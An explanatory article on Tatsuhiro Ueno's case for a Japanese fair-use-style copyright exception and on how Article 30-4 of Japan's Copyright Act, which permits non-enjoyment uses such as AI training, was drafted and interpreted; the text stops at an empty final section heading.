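# Tatsuhiro Ueno and the making of Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act

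## Japan's closed list of copyright exceptions and Ueno's proposal to open it

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission for purposes other than enjoying what the work expresses. The Diet, Japan's parliament, added the article in 2018. Its best-known use is to allow the copying of text, images and sound to train artificial intelligence. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor of copyright law at Waseda University in Tokyo, had argued for a more open exception since 2007. He later became a leading interpreter of the article and coined the description of Japan as a "machine learning paradise".

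Ueno taught at Rikkyo University from 2004 to 2012 and has been at Waseda since 2013, according to the National Institute of Informatics' profile *UENO Tatsuhiro*. Copyright is his main field, and from 2011 to 2014 he held a research grant on copyright exceptions. By 2009 he also had a seat on the Copyright Subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs. The subdivision advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright policy, so he was close to the official process while still publishing the case for changing the law.

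### A closed list, narrowly read

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, perform, transmit and adapt a work. A copyright exception allows a particular use without the author's permission, such as copying a recording at home or quoting a book in a review. Japanese lawyers call such a rule a limitation of rights.

The United States has specific copyright exceptions and also fair use, an open-ended rule under which courts weigh the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Courts can apply fair use to technologies that legislators did not foresee. Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970) had only a closed list of specific exceptions, which in 2007 ran from Article 30 to Article 49. A use that matched none of them infringed copyright, even if it did the owner no harm. The Chambers practice guide *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still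 describes Japanese law as having no general fair use or fair dealing, the British counterpart. In a Waseda University feature for lay readers, Ueno called the system "all-or-nothing" because the owner either can forbid a use or has no rights over it.

Ueno argued for change in a lecture to the Copyright Research and Information Center on 19 September 2007, and an English version followed in 2009. He gave Ueno (2007), *著作権法における権利制限規定の再検討* (roughly, "Re-examining the limitation provisions in copyright law"), the subtitle "The possibility of a Japanese-style fair use", which he admitted was meant to sound catchy.

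The argument starts from the way Japanese courts and commentators read the list. On the prevailing view the Act exists first of all to protect authors, every limit on their rights is a departure from that principle, and lawyers should construe departures strictly. Ueno took his main illustration from an older textbook by Hiroshi Saitô, a senior copyright scholar, who had written that protecting authors' rights was the Act's highest purpose and that fair use of works came in only exceptionally, in limited cases. (Saitô had happened to telephone that morning, and Ueno had told him that he would be quoting the book. Saitô thanked him.)

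This doctrine rested partly on a comma in Article 1 of the Act, which states the aim of protecting authors' rights while paying attention to the fair use of cultural works. When the bill was before the Diet, authors complained that the mention of fair use weakened their position. Kenji Adachi, then deputy head of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, replied that the drafters had put a comma after the words about fair use to make clear that authors' protection was primary and fair use secondary. Ueno cites a committee session of 6 June 1969 for this reply, and a later account that such explanations ended the authors' protests. He questioned whether a comma could change very much, but the priority Adachi read into it shaped the interpretation of the Act for decades.

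Ueno was willing to accept that exceptions should be read strictly, but he denied that limits on copyright are exceptions in the relevant sense. He argued that authors' rights and users' rights both rest on fundamental rights in the constitution. No explicit rule settles conflicts between them in advance, so copyright law and its interpretation must do so, without giving either side a fixed priority. He had developed this position in a 1999 article on the alteration of works. He added that putting authors first may have made sense when copyright was not well established in Japanese society and only publishers and broadcasters could copy or transmit works on any significant scale. By 2007 an individual could burn a DVD or put a file online, and in his view copyright law now also had to remove the harm caused by excessive protection.

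If neither side has constitutional priority, courts lose their reason for reading exceptions narrowly, but it does not follow that the Diet should write a new exception. To justify one, Ueno needed to show that sensible uses would remain unlawful, or at least legally uncertain, under the existing list.

Copying inside a company was one of Ueno's examples. Article 30 permits copying for use by oneself, in the family or in a similarly limited circle. Moriyuki Kato, whose commentary Ueno treats as the drafters' own view, put companies outside that circle, and the Tokyo District Court did the same in 1977 in a dispute over plans for a stage set. An employee who prints out another firm's web page therefore infringes copyright, at least on the face of the Act. So does one who copies the relevant pages of books the department already owns into a single project file, or who faxes a few pages to a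 manager at a distant meeting. Ueno borrowed these last two examples from Yoshiyuki Tamura, a copyright scholar then at Hokkaido University. Ueno acknowledged that many firms hold licences for internal copying, but he suspected that much copying fell outside them. A firm with an open website might also be taken to consent tacitly to visitors printing its pages, but that consent would not cover a third party's photograph that the firm had posted without permission. Kato himself illustrated lawful private copying with a company president whose secretary makes the copies, which Ueno suggested was a slip.

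When no listed exception covered a harmless use, judges often found other grounds for allowing it. One court held that a painting on the side of a city bus was "permanently installed", which brought it under the exception for public art. Another found that photographs in a lighting catalogue did not infringe copyright in a piece of calligraphy they showed, because it was too small for a viewer to perceive its aesthetic qualities. Ueno thought the second court's reasoning was dangerous for owners as well as users, since it would allow someone to cut the calligraphy out of the catalogue and sell it on key rings. Other decisions and commentators relied on implied consent or abuse of rights. In 1976 the Tokyo High Court accepted a parody photomontage as fair use, although nothing in the text of the Act supported this. Scholars attacked the ruling and the Supreme Court overturned it. Ueno also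 rejected an unwritten fair use defence, because a detailed closed list implies that the legislature meant to leave other uses out.

### The general saving clause

Ueno wanted the Diet to go on adding specific exceptions because they make clear what people may do, but he doubted that they could ever be enough. The Diet adds them after the technology they address has appeared, and they had become very intricate. A 2006 amendment, for example, let repairers make temporary copies of a mobile phone's contents during maintenance or repair, but on the accepted reading it did not cover copying for a customer who was simply changing to a newer model. Such detail strengthens the inference that anything the provisions omit is forbidden.

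Ueno proposed a general saving clause, a catch-all exception placed after the specific ones, which he sketched as a new Article 49-2. It would permit uses not covered by Article 30 and the articles following it if they were "justified" (or, in his alternative wording, "unavoidable") in light of certain factors. A second sentence could exclude uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

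The draft had a row of dots where the factors would go. Ueno said that the clause had to state them and that a bare rule allowing "fair use of works" would be unacceptable, but he left choosing the factors for later. He suggested possible sources, including phrases already in the Act, such as "the nature of the work" and "the purpose and manner of the use", the considerations in American fair use, and the three-step test. That test is a treaty standard requiring Japan to confine exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Ueno included the second sentence of his draft largely to satisfy this test, and he mentioned a duty to pay compensation as another possibility. The requirement of "certain special cases" is awkward for any general clause, and he left that problem open.

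Despite the lecture's subtitle, Ueno's proposal was more modest than American fair use. The US statute puts its fair use section before the specific exceptions. Ueno's clause would come after Japan's specific exceptions and cover only uses that they had missed and that were comparable to the ones they covered. He conceded that the only difference might be position, but he expected strong resistance to a general clause at the start of the chapter, where it could give the impression that copyright is limited as a matter of principle. The placement fits his description of himself, early in the lecture, as a scholar who worries whether practitioners will be able to adopt his views.

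Putting the catch-all at the end would also have mattered legally, because the specific exceptions would become examples of a general idea and a judge could compare a new use with them. Once it was accepted that the clause covered some standard type of use, the Diet could add that type to the list. Ueno described this as a "soft" general clause, which gives fair results in individual cases, working together with "hard" specific rules, which give legal certainty.

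Ueno could point to a model inside the Act, Article 20, which protects an author's right to object to alterations of a work. It permits three specific kinds of alteration (changes of wording for school textbooks, building extensions, and the debugging or upgrading of software). A fourth item permits other changes that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and the purpose and manner of its use. The official Adachi had defended this item before a Diet subcommittee in March 1970, calling it a "saving clause" in English. Ueno's own lecture brings out an obvious weakness in this precedent. The courts had hardly ever applied the item, because the authors-first doctrine required them to read it especially strictly. They could have treated a saving clause for copyright as a whole the same way, so Ueno needed to challenge the doctrine as well as draft the clause.

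### The objections

Authors had opposed the Article 20 catch-all when the Diet was considering it, fearing that its vague wording would be read more broadly over the years until little of the right remained. In 1970, one witness asked the subcommittee to delete the item and described a publisher whose editors had altered a painter's pictures for a children's book without asking. Saitô sided with the authors, warning in 1971 that an indefinite concept might gradually expand and cut deeply into authors' personal rights. The same worry applies with more force to a clause covering every kind of use. Ueno replied that a sweeping "exception" seems outrageous only to someone who assumes that protection is the rule and limitation the exception, and he had given his reasons for dropping that assumption. The proviso on unreasonable harm was a more concrete reassurance.

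Saitô had a different argument against American fair use in particular. The doctrine developed case by case through precedent, and he thought that method poorly suited a country whose legal thinking gives most weight to statutes. Ueno's proposal addresses much of this objection by keeping the statutory list and requiring judges to apply written factors.

Ueno's longest reply was to the objection that the clause would create uncertainty because nobody would know in advance what it allowed. He answered that the law was already unpredictable, since courts were creating unwritten exceptions by stretching the statute or relying on implied consent, without agreeing on which circumstances mattered. A clause that named those circumstances would make decisions easier to predict. He also denied that an uncertain rule is necessarily a bad one. Because clear rules never cover everything, Japan's Civil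 Code contains very general provisions, such as Article 90, which makes acts contrary to public policy void, and Article 709, the basic rule on liability for wrongful harm.

This reply works well for someone already in court. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to launch a service, which would have had to wait for the first judgments. Because the factors were still unspecified in 2007, copyright owners could hardly judge how much they would lose under the proposal.

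### What the Diet did first

*Japan Considers Fair-Use Clause Based on U.S. Copyright Law* (Loo, 2008) reported in May 2008 that the government's group in charge of copyright reform was tentatively proposing a fair use clause similar to the American one. The Diet, however, first lengthened the list of specific exceptions. Ueno's later chapter *A General Clause on Copyright Limitations in Civil Law Countries* (2021) notes the large number added in 2009 and 2012. They included provisions for web search engines and for internet auctions, where someone selling a painting needs to show a picture of it. Both problems appear in the 2007 lecture, but that is weak evidence of its influence, because Tamura had written about the auctions in 2006 and the government's intellectual property plan of May 2007 had already taken up search engines.

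The 2009 additions included old Article 47-7, an exception for information analysis. It allowed people to record or adapt works as far as necessary to extract elements such as words, sounds or images from a large amount of information by computer, and to compare, classify or perform other "statistical analysis" on them. It applied to both commercial and non-commercial analysis, so the closed list already covered a good deal of machine learning.

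The wording had two weak points. The term "statistical analysis" left doubt about methods based on other kinds of mathematics, which by some accounts include deep learning. It also gave little help to engineers who take a program apart to see how it works. At a January 2019 symposium, recorded in Meiji University's *平成30年著作権法改正の評価と課題* (2019), the copyright scholar Koji Okumura of Keio University said that such reverse engineering had probably not counted as statistical. Ueno reached the same result from another phrase in the wording, because a single program was not a "large amount of information".

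The article's other weakness was that it covered only recording and adaptation. A company could compile works for its own analysis, but the article did not authorise it to send that collection to the public over a network, so a developer who wanted to share training data needed another legal basis.

The campaign for a Japanese fair use clause continued after 2009 and ended, for the time being, with the 2012 amendment. During the official deliberations, the Copyright Subdivision had sorted the uses that should be allowed into three types. Type C covered uses in which nobody perceives the work in order to enjoy its expression, which is close to the idea behind the present Article 30-4. The Diet enacted much narrower rules. The 2012 amendment created an earlier Article 30-4, which let people use works in tests for developing technology, such as a manufacturer's trial recordings on a new video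 recorder. It also added a few other specific rules, including one for works that appear by accident in the background of a photograph.

Satoshi Ikemura, a lawyer on secondment to the Agency for Cultural Affairs from 2009 to 2012, worked on that amendment and spoke about it at the Meiji symposium. He recalled that one of the very first drafts had turned type C into a provision much like the general wording that the Diet adopted in 2018. He took it to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which reviews bills before they go to the Diet, and officials there told him on the spot that it was impossible and that he should start again. This is one participant's memory, told with many jokes some seven years later, but Ikemura had helped to write the text he was describing. He also recalled that Nobuhiro Nakayama, one of Japan's most eminent copyright scholars, had called the version that survived "gutted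 fair use".

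## How the 2015–2018 deliberations produced Article 30-4, and Ueno's part in them

Nagayama and Ueno had a higher opinion of the 2012 amendment than Nakayama did. Nagayama, who headed the Agency's copyright division at the time, thought that the Diet had achieved much of type C but called the rest homework. By this he meant mainly new services that fell just outside tightly worded exceptions such as the one for search engines. Ueno was more satisfied. He said that he had to a fair degree achieved his original aim, which was to get Japan to debate a general clause. He also thought two of the new provisions, including the earlier Article 30-4, were general enough to cope with future changes. Koji Okumura (2017) quotes all three in his lecture slides *著作権法制の明日* ("Copyright law tomorrow") and gives his own view that Japan still needed a general exception for unforeseen uses.

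Businesses kept asking for more exceptions, notably for cloud services. In February 2015 a subcommittee of the Copyright Subdivision found no clear factual case for a new cloud exception and recommended better licensing, as the performers' rights centre CPRA (2017) recounts in *柔軟性のある権利制限規定について* ("On flexible limitation provisions"). But in May the intellectual property commission of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) called for flexible exceptions, and in June the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters put them in its annual plan. Also in June, the Copyright Subdivision's Legal and Basic Issues Subcommittee decided to create a working team, which began its discussions in October.

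Takuya Akiyama, then an assistant director in the Agency's copyright division, set up that team. At the Meiji symposium of January 2019, he said that the fair use debate had become an "air war", in which adopting fair use was an end in itself and few people asked what it was needed for. He also suspected that outsiders thought the Agency acted only when the LDP or the Headquarters told it to, knew nothing about industry, favoured copyright owners, and let other parts of government gut its proposals. He wanted to win back their trust by starting from specific problems. Akiyama was describing his own project, but the dated records of the process support the sequence he gave.

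### The call for needs

In July 2015 the Agency asked the public which uses of works the law was obstructing. It received 112 submissions (Okumura's slides give 114) from technology companies, libraries, disability groups, users' associations and individuals. The working team graded the submissions on how clearly they described the need, whether an exception was well justified, and how urgent the matter was.

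Akiyama's slides reproduce one submission that led to legislation, a request for search services covering material not on the internet, such as printed books, street scenes or a song playing nearby, and for analysis services such as the plagiarism checker Turnitin. To run either service, a company must first copy a very large number of works into a database. According to the submission, nobody perceives and enjoys the works at that stage, and users would later see only thumbnails or short extracts. The working team accepted this reasoning almost in full. Akiyama praised the submission as carefully thought through, from the problem to the solution.

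The team gave priority to six needs:

- search services that locate works
- information analysis services
- copying in the back end of computer systems
- translation services
- reverse engineering of software
- other services linking computer systems to the physical world, such as support for teaching or for disabled people

The list does not name AI training, although AI training depends on back-end copying and information analysis. Someone had also asked for an exception for the minor copying that companies do routinely, which was one of Ueno's main examples in 2007. The team did not prioritize that request, and it also left out parody.

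### What companies said about flexible rules

The working team then set up a study group on the effects of flexibility, with specialists in constitutional, civil and criminal law, the sociology of law, and economics. In fiscal 2016 they worked alongside an outside research institute. They asked whether a flexible exception would encourage fair uses, whether it would encourage unfair ones, how far courts rather than the Diet should make the rules, and whether a vague exception was compatible with criminal law, since copyright infringement can be a crime.

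The researchers sent a questionnaire to 3,693 listed companies, and 469 (12.7%) replied. Of these, 37.1% would start a new business only if they were certain it was lawful, and another 44.1% only if it was very probably lawful. About 60% were reluctant to do anything that might get them sued. The researchers also described four ways of writing an exception and asked how much easier each would make it to develop a business.

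| Way of writing the exception | Much easier | Somewhat easier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific types of service and conditions | 22.5% | 42.2% | 64.7% |
| Specific types and conditions, plus anything equivalent | 18.3% | 50.3% | 68.6% |
| Types and conditions in somewhat abstract terms | 5.1% | 27.7% | 32.8% |
| No specific types, only factors to weigh | 3.2% | 13.8% | 17.0% |

The council relied heavily on the last row, which describes a fair-use-style rule. The most popular design, a list of specific uses that also allows equivalent ones, has much the same structure as Ueno's general saving clause. The answers are therefore strong evidence against a rule that only lists factors, but much weaker evidence against allowing uses beyond a specific list.

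The sample also leaned towards cautious companies. Almost seven in eight companies did not reply, and the survey left out unlisted firms, including most start-ups, which may be more willing to take legal risks. The council accepted that a flexible rule would help the minority of firms willing to risk litigation but expected it to have little effect on the rest. Even the companies that replied were divided about rules that develop through court decisions. About 64% agreed that such rules adapt more easily to changing times, while 48% agreed that the uncertainty would deter people from using works and 47% that extra lawsuits would be a burden.

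In studying unfair uses, the researchers also surveyed about 20,000 individuals, only 13% of whom said they were familiar with copyright law. Copyright owners who sue in Japan often lose money, because the country has no statutory damages and losers don't pay winners' legal fees. The Recording Industry Association of Japan reported spending about 100 million yen a year on fighting infringement and recovering about 3 million. The council concluded that a very flexible exception would encourage mistaken or careless infringement, and that owners would have to pay for more lawsuits or tolerate the infringement.

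The council also examined a popular argument for fair use, that Google had taken over the Japanese search market because copyright law held back Japanese competitors. The Japanese search engine goo had been collecting web pages without asking permission since 1997, just as Google did. In 2003 goo switched to Google's technology, citing the size and quality of Google's database. The council found no good reason to attribute Google's success to copyright law, though it did not rule out some effect.

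### From one general clause to three layers

The subcommittee published its interim report in February 2017, and the Copyright Subdivision issued the final report in April. Both rejected a single general clause. Besides the survey results, the council gave two legal reasons. It thought the Diet, which has democratic legitimacy, should settle questions of public interest and political conflict, whereas a fair use clause would leave many of them to judges. It also doubted that such a clause would be clear enough for criminal law.

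The Supreme Court requires a criminal provision to let an ordinary person judge whether it applies to a particular act. The council thought that people could not predict the outcome when a court had to weigh an unspecified social benefit against harm to the copyright owner. It then applied the same test to an exception, worded very closely to type C of 2011, for uses that do not serve to enjoy a work's expression. According to Okumura's summary of the report, this wording met the test. An ordinary reader could work out the sense of "enjoyment" from its dictionary meaning, and existing exceptions, including old Article 47-7, supplied examples. The word let the drafters describe a broad class of uses without asking anyone to decide what was fair.

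Politics may also have limited what the council could propose. In April 2016, at the start of the survey's fiscal year, the LDP's policy council asked for flexible exceptions that would still be clear, for example by listing a limited set of purposes. The party was thus already leaning away from an open-ended clause before the survey results came in.

In place of one clause, the council sorted uses into three layers according to the harm they could do to copyright owners:

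- **Layer one: uses that normally do owners no harm.** People ultimately pay for a work in order to enjoy it, and copyright protects that income by controlling the copying and distribution that come first. Storing works in a system's back end, testing recording equipment and caching data do not cost the owner a sale. The council wanted broad, flexible wording for these uses. For software it counted use of the program's functions as enjoyment, which allowed it to place reverse engineering in this layer.
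- **Layer two: uses that do slight harm.** The main case is a search or analysis service that shows a short extract or a thumbnail with its results. Users do enjoy a little of the work, so the council wanted a fairly flexible exception confined to minor uses.
- **Layer three: uses that may compete with the work's normal market but serve a public purpose.** Education, news reporting and access for disabled people belong here. The council left these to the Diet, which would weigh each purpose separately. It put translation services in this group too.

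The scheme gives judges the most discretion where copyright owners have the least to lose. But it depends on the claim that income from a work comes from people enjoying it, which copyright owners disputed.

### Industry and copyright owners

The Japan Business Federation (Keidanren) and the Japan Intellectual Property Association supported the plan. Keidanren called it the best measure available because it kept the law predictable enough for companies to judge their legal risks. But the Japan Association of New Economy, which represents internet businesses, and a users' group asked for a general exception that could cover uses nobody had yet imagined. The federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers pointed out that the plan did not address needs unrelated to digital networks. The electronics industry association welcomed the proposals but wanted discussion of a general clause to continue.

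Copyright owners mostly feared something close to fair use. The recording industry's association predicted "defiant infringement", in which users insist their copying is lawful and owners give up because suing costs too much. Film companies argued that rules made by courts after the event did not suit Japan's legal system.

The Japan Book Publishers Association responded in more detail on 29 March 2017 in its opinion on the interim report, *中間まとめに対する意見* (2017). It said that it could accept parts of the plan on certain conditions, and that the government should treat the outcome as a rejection of American fair use. It also challenged the basis of layer one, arguing that authors, editors and publishers spend money to put a work into a form that others can use, so anyone who uses the work benefits from that spending, whether or not they enjoy the expression. The association therefore wanted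 every exception to serve some public interest. It believed that an exception justified only by the absence of harm would undermine copyright as private property. It also asked for limits to stop companies from building hidden archives under the pretext of search or analysis.

The publishers got part of what they wanted. They had asked for layer two to be limited expressly to "minor" uses, and the Diet included that word in Article 47-5. It did not add a public-interest condition to Article 30-4, though the article has a proviso against unreasonable harm. CPRA's legal adviser, Hiroshi Fujiwara, similarly questioned whether a use outside a work's original market leaves the owner's interests unaffected. Akiyama's summary was that the owners disliked fair use but did not reject the government's plan.

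### The bill

The government had hoped to bring a bill to the Diet in 2017. In May that year the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters called for a bill to be submitted promptly. Its *知的財産推進計画2017* ("Intellectual Property Promotion Plan 2017") also asked the education ministry to consider, while designing the exceptions, how developers might share AI training data beyond a fixed group of partners. Old Article 47-7 did not cover such sharing.

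The council had left open whether layer one needed one provision or several. The bill split layer one between Article 30-4, on uses that do not aim at enjoyment, and Article 47-4, on caching and other copying incidental to running computers. Layer two became Article 47-5. The drafters also merged older exceptions, such as Article 47-7, into the new ones. Sawada (2018), a lawyer on secondment to the Agency, explains in *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* ("Outline of the 2018 amendment") that if a flexible provision and a specific one with the same rationale stood side by side, readers might infer that any similar use the specific provision did not mention was unlawful. Ueno had made the same point in 2007, but he had wanted to keep the specific exceptions.

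The Cabinet approved the bill on 23 February 2018. A committee of the House of Representatives debated it on 6 April, heard witnesses on 11 April and approved it on 13 April. The full house passed it on 17 April. In the House of Councillors, a committee heard witnesses on 15 May and approved the bill on 17 May, and the full house passed it into law the next day. The government promulgated the law on 25 May, and the flexible exceptions took effect on 1 January 2019.

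Some Diet members had asked whether industry could manage without fair use. Yoshimura, head of Keidanren's industrial technology bureau, told the upper house committee on 15 May that the bill struck a reasonable balance and suited Japan's circumstances. He said it would let companies develop AI without worrying about copyright. Akiyama, who was listening, later admitted he had nearly cried.

### Who shaped the text

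Akiyama's part is well documented. He set up the working team and took the project through to the amendment. He credited the officials who had worked on the 2012 amendment, including Ikemura, the lawyer whose early draft of type C the Cabinet Legislation Bureau had rejected. Akiyama thought their struggle made it possible to get the 2018 text past the same bureau. The core of Article 30-4 thus came from the council's work in 2011, and the 2015 submissions supplied new reasons for enacting it.

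Ueno's part is much harder to establish. He was a member of the Copyright Subdivision by 2009, but it is unconfirmed whether he belonged to the subcommittee, the working team or the study group in 2015–2017, or what, if anything, he said in their meetings about flexibility, information analysis or enjoyment. Akiyama told the Meiji audience that some of the day's speakers were council members, but he did not name them. Neither he nor Okumura nor Sawada credits Ueno with any of the wording.

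A committee of the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, which reported in April 2016, considered a catch-all provision similar to Ueno's general saving clause. The provision would have followed the listed exceptions and allowed further uses where they were "unavoidable". The committee compared it with American fair use and with an exception for uses that do not involve enjoyment. Okumura reproduces the comparison but does not say who proposed the catch-all. The term "unavoidable" appears in Ueno's own draft, but also in Article 20 of the Act, so the committee could have arrived at it independently. The council then developed the non-enjoyment exception instead of the catch-all.

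Okumura starts his history of the debate with Ueno's 2007 lecture, followed by Nakayama's 2008 work. He notes that the usual view before then was that a general exception did not suit Japan. Akiyama mentioned Ueno only once in his talk, for calling Japan a "machine learning paradise", a description based on old Article 47-7.

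## What Article 30-4 allows and the reasoning Ueno gives for it

Article 30-4 consists of two sentences and three numbered examples. The first sentence lets anyone use a work in the situations the examples describe, or in any other situation where the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. The use may take any form but must not go beyond what its purpose requires. The second sentence, the proviso, withdraws this permission if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the work's type and purpose and how it is used.

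In October 2019, almost ten months after the article took effect, the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2019) published guidance on it, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (roughly, "Basic approach to the flexible limitation provisions"). The Agency went through the article phrase by phrase and noted that its views do not bind the courts.

### The parts of the article

The three examples are typical non-enjoyment uses:

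1. Tests to develop technology for recording or otherwise using works, such as copying music to check the sound of a loudspeaker.
2. Information analysis, which means extracting and comparing elements of a large amount of information, as in training an AI model.
3. Any other use in which no human perceives the work's expression, such as copying in the back end of a computer system. Running a program does not count, because that is how people normally use one.

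The second example replaced old Article 47-7. The drafters removed the troublesome word "statistical" and the requirement to use a computer, so a researcher can copy newspaper articles and classify them by hand.

The opening clause can also cover a use that matches none of the examples. A linguist, for instance, may copy texts to trace how writers have spelled a word over the years. Although the linguist is not developing technology, the copying is not done to enjoy the texts.

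The words "by any means" cover copying, selling copies, sending them over a network, screening, translating and adapting. So a company that has collected training data can now pass it to other developers, as long as they use it only to develop AI. The work does not have to be public already. The Agency's reason was that developers who gather material from the internet cannot realistically check whether an authorised person put each item there.

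How much use counts as necessary depends on the purpose of the use. Takeshi Maeda (2019), a copyright scholar at Kobe University, discussed this limit in his slides for the Meiji symposium, *柔軟な権利制限規定について* ("On the flexible limitation provisions"). He thought the drafters were worried that people would make copies for another purpose and then use them for enjoyment. The Agency gave the example of a manufacturer that reproduces artworks to test a new Japanese paper. If the manufacturer uses the works more than the test reasonably requires, a court might conclude that enjoyment was one of its purposes.

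To decide whether the proviso applies, the Agency asks whether the use conflicts with a market in which the owner already exploits the work, or would obstruct a potential future market. Its one concrete example is a database sold in a form ready for information analysis. Another company cannot copy that database for analysis without permission, because it would be taking what the owner sells. The Agency adds that the proviso helps Japan meet its treaty obligations, and that uses the old Article 47-7 was meant to allow remain lawful.

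### Why "thoughts or sentiments"

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Article 30-4 might seem to reverse this, since it refers to enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work rather than the expression. Read literally, it would let someone enjoy the expression without permission as long as they ignored the thoughts behind it. Imamura, who moderated the Meiji panel, said that some people had raised this concern, and then asked Akiyama why the drafters had chosen those words.

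Akiyama replied that they had followed the definition of a work in Article 2, which the official translation of the Copyright Act gives as "a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments" in the literary, academic, artistic or musical domain. He thought that enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work meant, in substance, enjoying its expression. If someone copies a detective novel only to learn the murderer's trick, they are seeking an idea, so Article 30-4 covers the copying.

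Akiyama said the drafters had checked how other Japanese statutes used the verb "enjoy", since the Cabinet Legislation Bureau examines such details closely. In those laws, people "enjoy" things of value, such as benefits or financial gains, and "thoughts or sentiments" seemed to fit that usage better than "the expression".

Maeda reached a similar result by dividing enjoyment into two steps. A person must perceive the expression and receive some thought or feeling through it. In his view, even a simple response to what the work conveys is enough for the second step. For programs he dropped the first step, because someone can benefit from a program's functions without seeing the code.

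### Enjoyment as the proper subject of copyright

The government justifies the article with the council's economic argument for layer one, that a use without enjoyment does not normally cost the owner a sale. Ueno gave a different justification when the Meiji panel discussed archives. He said that enjoyment is the ordinary kind of use that copyright exists to control. In his view, owners never properly had the right to forbid acts that do not lead to enjoyment, so an exception for such acts can be broad.

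Akiyama held a similar view. He thought most people would already accept that owners have no need to enforce their rights in such cases, and that the article did little more than confirm this.

The economic account depends on owners losing no income, which the book publishers had disputed in 2017. Ueno's account is about the purpose of the right, so showing that an owner could have charged for data analysis would not be enough to refute it. It also fits his 2007 argument that limits on copyright are not departures from a general principle of protection. But the Act defines reproduction as the physical replication of a work by any method, without reference to enjoyment. Ueno was therefore describing what copyright ought to cover, and the publishers could simply disagree.

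The proviso creates a further difficulty for both accounts, because it is hard to see when it could ever apply if non-enjoyment uses do the owner no economic harm or were never within the owner's control. Maeda raised this problem in his slides and suggested two answers. The first, which he thought was probably the government's position, is that the law sometimes protects income from non-enjoyment uses, at least for functional works such as databases made for analysts. The second, which he preferred, is that an analyst who uses such a database for its intended purpose is enjoying it in the sense that matters for copyright. The proviso would then apply mainly where a use created a very high risk that people would later use the copies for enjoyment.

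Maeda's answer keeps the theory consistent, but it gives "enjoyment" a meaning far from the dictionary one. The Agency deals with the database under the proviso, which fits the text more easily but requires accepting that the law protects a market for some non-enjoyment uses.

### A saving clause in a different place

At the start of the panel, Ueno described the amendment as the culmination of more than ten years of debate about a Japanese fair use clause, according to Meiji University's transcript. He acknowledged that the Diet had not enacted the clause he had originally imagined.

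He nevertheless found a catch-all in the new law. The opening clause of Article 30-4 covers the numbered examples and "other" non-enjoyment uses. Article 47-4, on copying incidental to running computers, has a similar structure. Ueno admitted that it sounded odd to put a catch-all at the beginning, but he saw a practical advantage in it because the Diet can add examples without moving it. In Article 20, his model in 2007, the catch-all is the fourth item and would have to be renumbered whenever the Diet added a specific case above it.

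He also argued that the new provisions' lack of clarity, which had drawn complaints, was a merit, because people had called for fair use to get exceptions that could cope with new technology and a wide variety of uses. He had made these points in an article for the yearbook 年報知的財産法 (roughly, "Annual Report of Intellectual Property Law"), which had gone on sale about two weeks earlier.

Article 30-4 partly resembles Ueno's proposal, but it covers only non-enjoyment uses. It therefore does little for an employee who prints out another firm's web page for colleagues to read, which was one of his main examples in 2007.

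His praise for the lack of clarity also contrasts with the official reasoning, since the council had accepted the non-enjoyment test partly because it thought ordinary people could understand it. Maeda's explanation is compatible with both views. He explained that the Diet decided which interest copyright protects and left the courts to apply that decision to particular cases, and he thought people could usually predict the outcomes from common sense.

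### From AI training to a single photograph

The panel then tested the article on a series of cases. Nobody disputed that it covers training an AI model on many works. The Agency later explained that only humans can enjoy a work in the sense of Article 30-4, so a machine that processes a novel does not enjoy it.

Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer who advises artists and publishers, offered a harder case based on Google's DeepDream. A user gives the program one photograph of a fire, which it analyzes in depth and can then use to make any other picture look fiery. Fukui showed the audience a hummingbird that seemed to be made of flames. Its composition did not resemble that of the fire photograph, and he thought the article allowed the use, but he asked the others whether they agreed.

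Maeda was certain that the opening clause applied, as long as the finished picture was not similar to the photograph in the copyright sense. He was less sure about the information analysis example, which requires a "large amount of information". As he understood it, the drafters chose that example because someone who collects thousands of works is unlikely to be appreciating each one. There is more reason to suspect that someone who copies a single work is doing so to appreciate it, but the facts of this case removed that suspicion.

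Ueno also relied on the opening clause, which permits reverse engineering. Old Article 47-7 did not, so he argued that the new clause must permit the analysis of other single works too. He acknowledged that one could call a photograph a large amount of information, or point out that it contained many flames. But by that reasoning a single program would also have been a large amount of information, and reverse engineering would have been lawful before the amendment, which contradicted the accepted view.

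Okumura accepted the result but disagreed about the example. He argued that the information does not have to consist of separate works, since a computer analyses a photograph pixel by pixel and only a human sees it as one item. He thought the old law had already let a researcher count how often a word appeared in a single novel. The Agency later supported his reading in guidance that treated the analysis of the sounds in one song as information analysis. Either way, the opening clause covers what Fukui's user does.

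Reverse engineering raised few problems. According to the Agency, an engineer may even run the program while examining it, as long as the aim is not to benefit from its functions. The Agency suggested that engineers could prove their purpose by using a separate computer and writing up the results. But software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and Ikemura asked whether a copyright exception could override such terms. Akiyama replied that the council had left this to interpretation, and that the Diet had passed the new exceptions without an explicit understanding that they would override contracts. Ikemura took this to mean that each user must decide whether to accept the risk.

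### When the output keeps the original

Ueno compared Fukui's example to Everfilter, an app that had turned users' photographs into scenes in the style of the animator Makoto Shinkai, with parts of the skies taken directly from Shinkai's work. Ueno thought it would be a problem if the processed hummingbird kept creative expression from the fire photograph in the same way. Fukui agreed that this was the central issue. He expected many services to analyse a work and then add sound effects or filters to increase the user's pleasure, and he did not know how far Article 30-4 would cover them.

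In its guidance, the Agency discusses a similar case in which a company copies photographs of a place to build a three-dimensional computer model of it. Extracting information about the place is a non-enjoyment use. But if viewers will be able to recognise the essential features of a photograph in the finished images, the article does not cover copying that photograph into them.

### Music lessons, parody and archives

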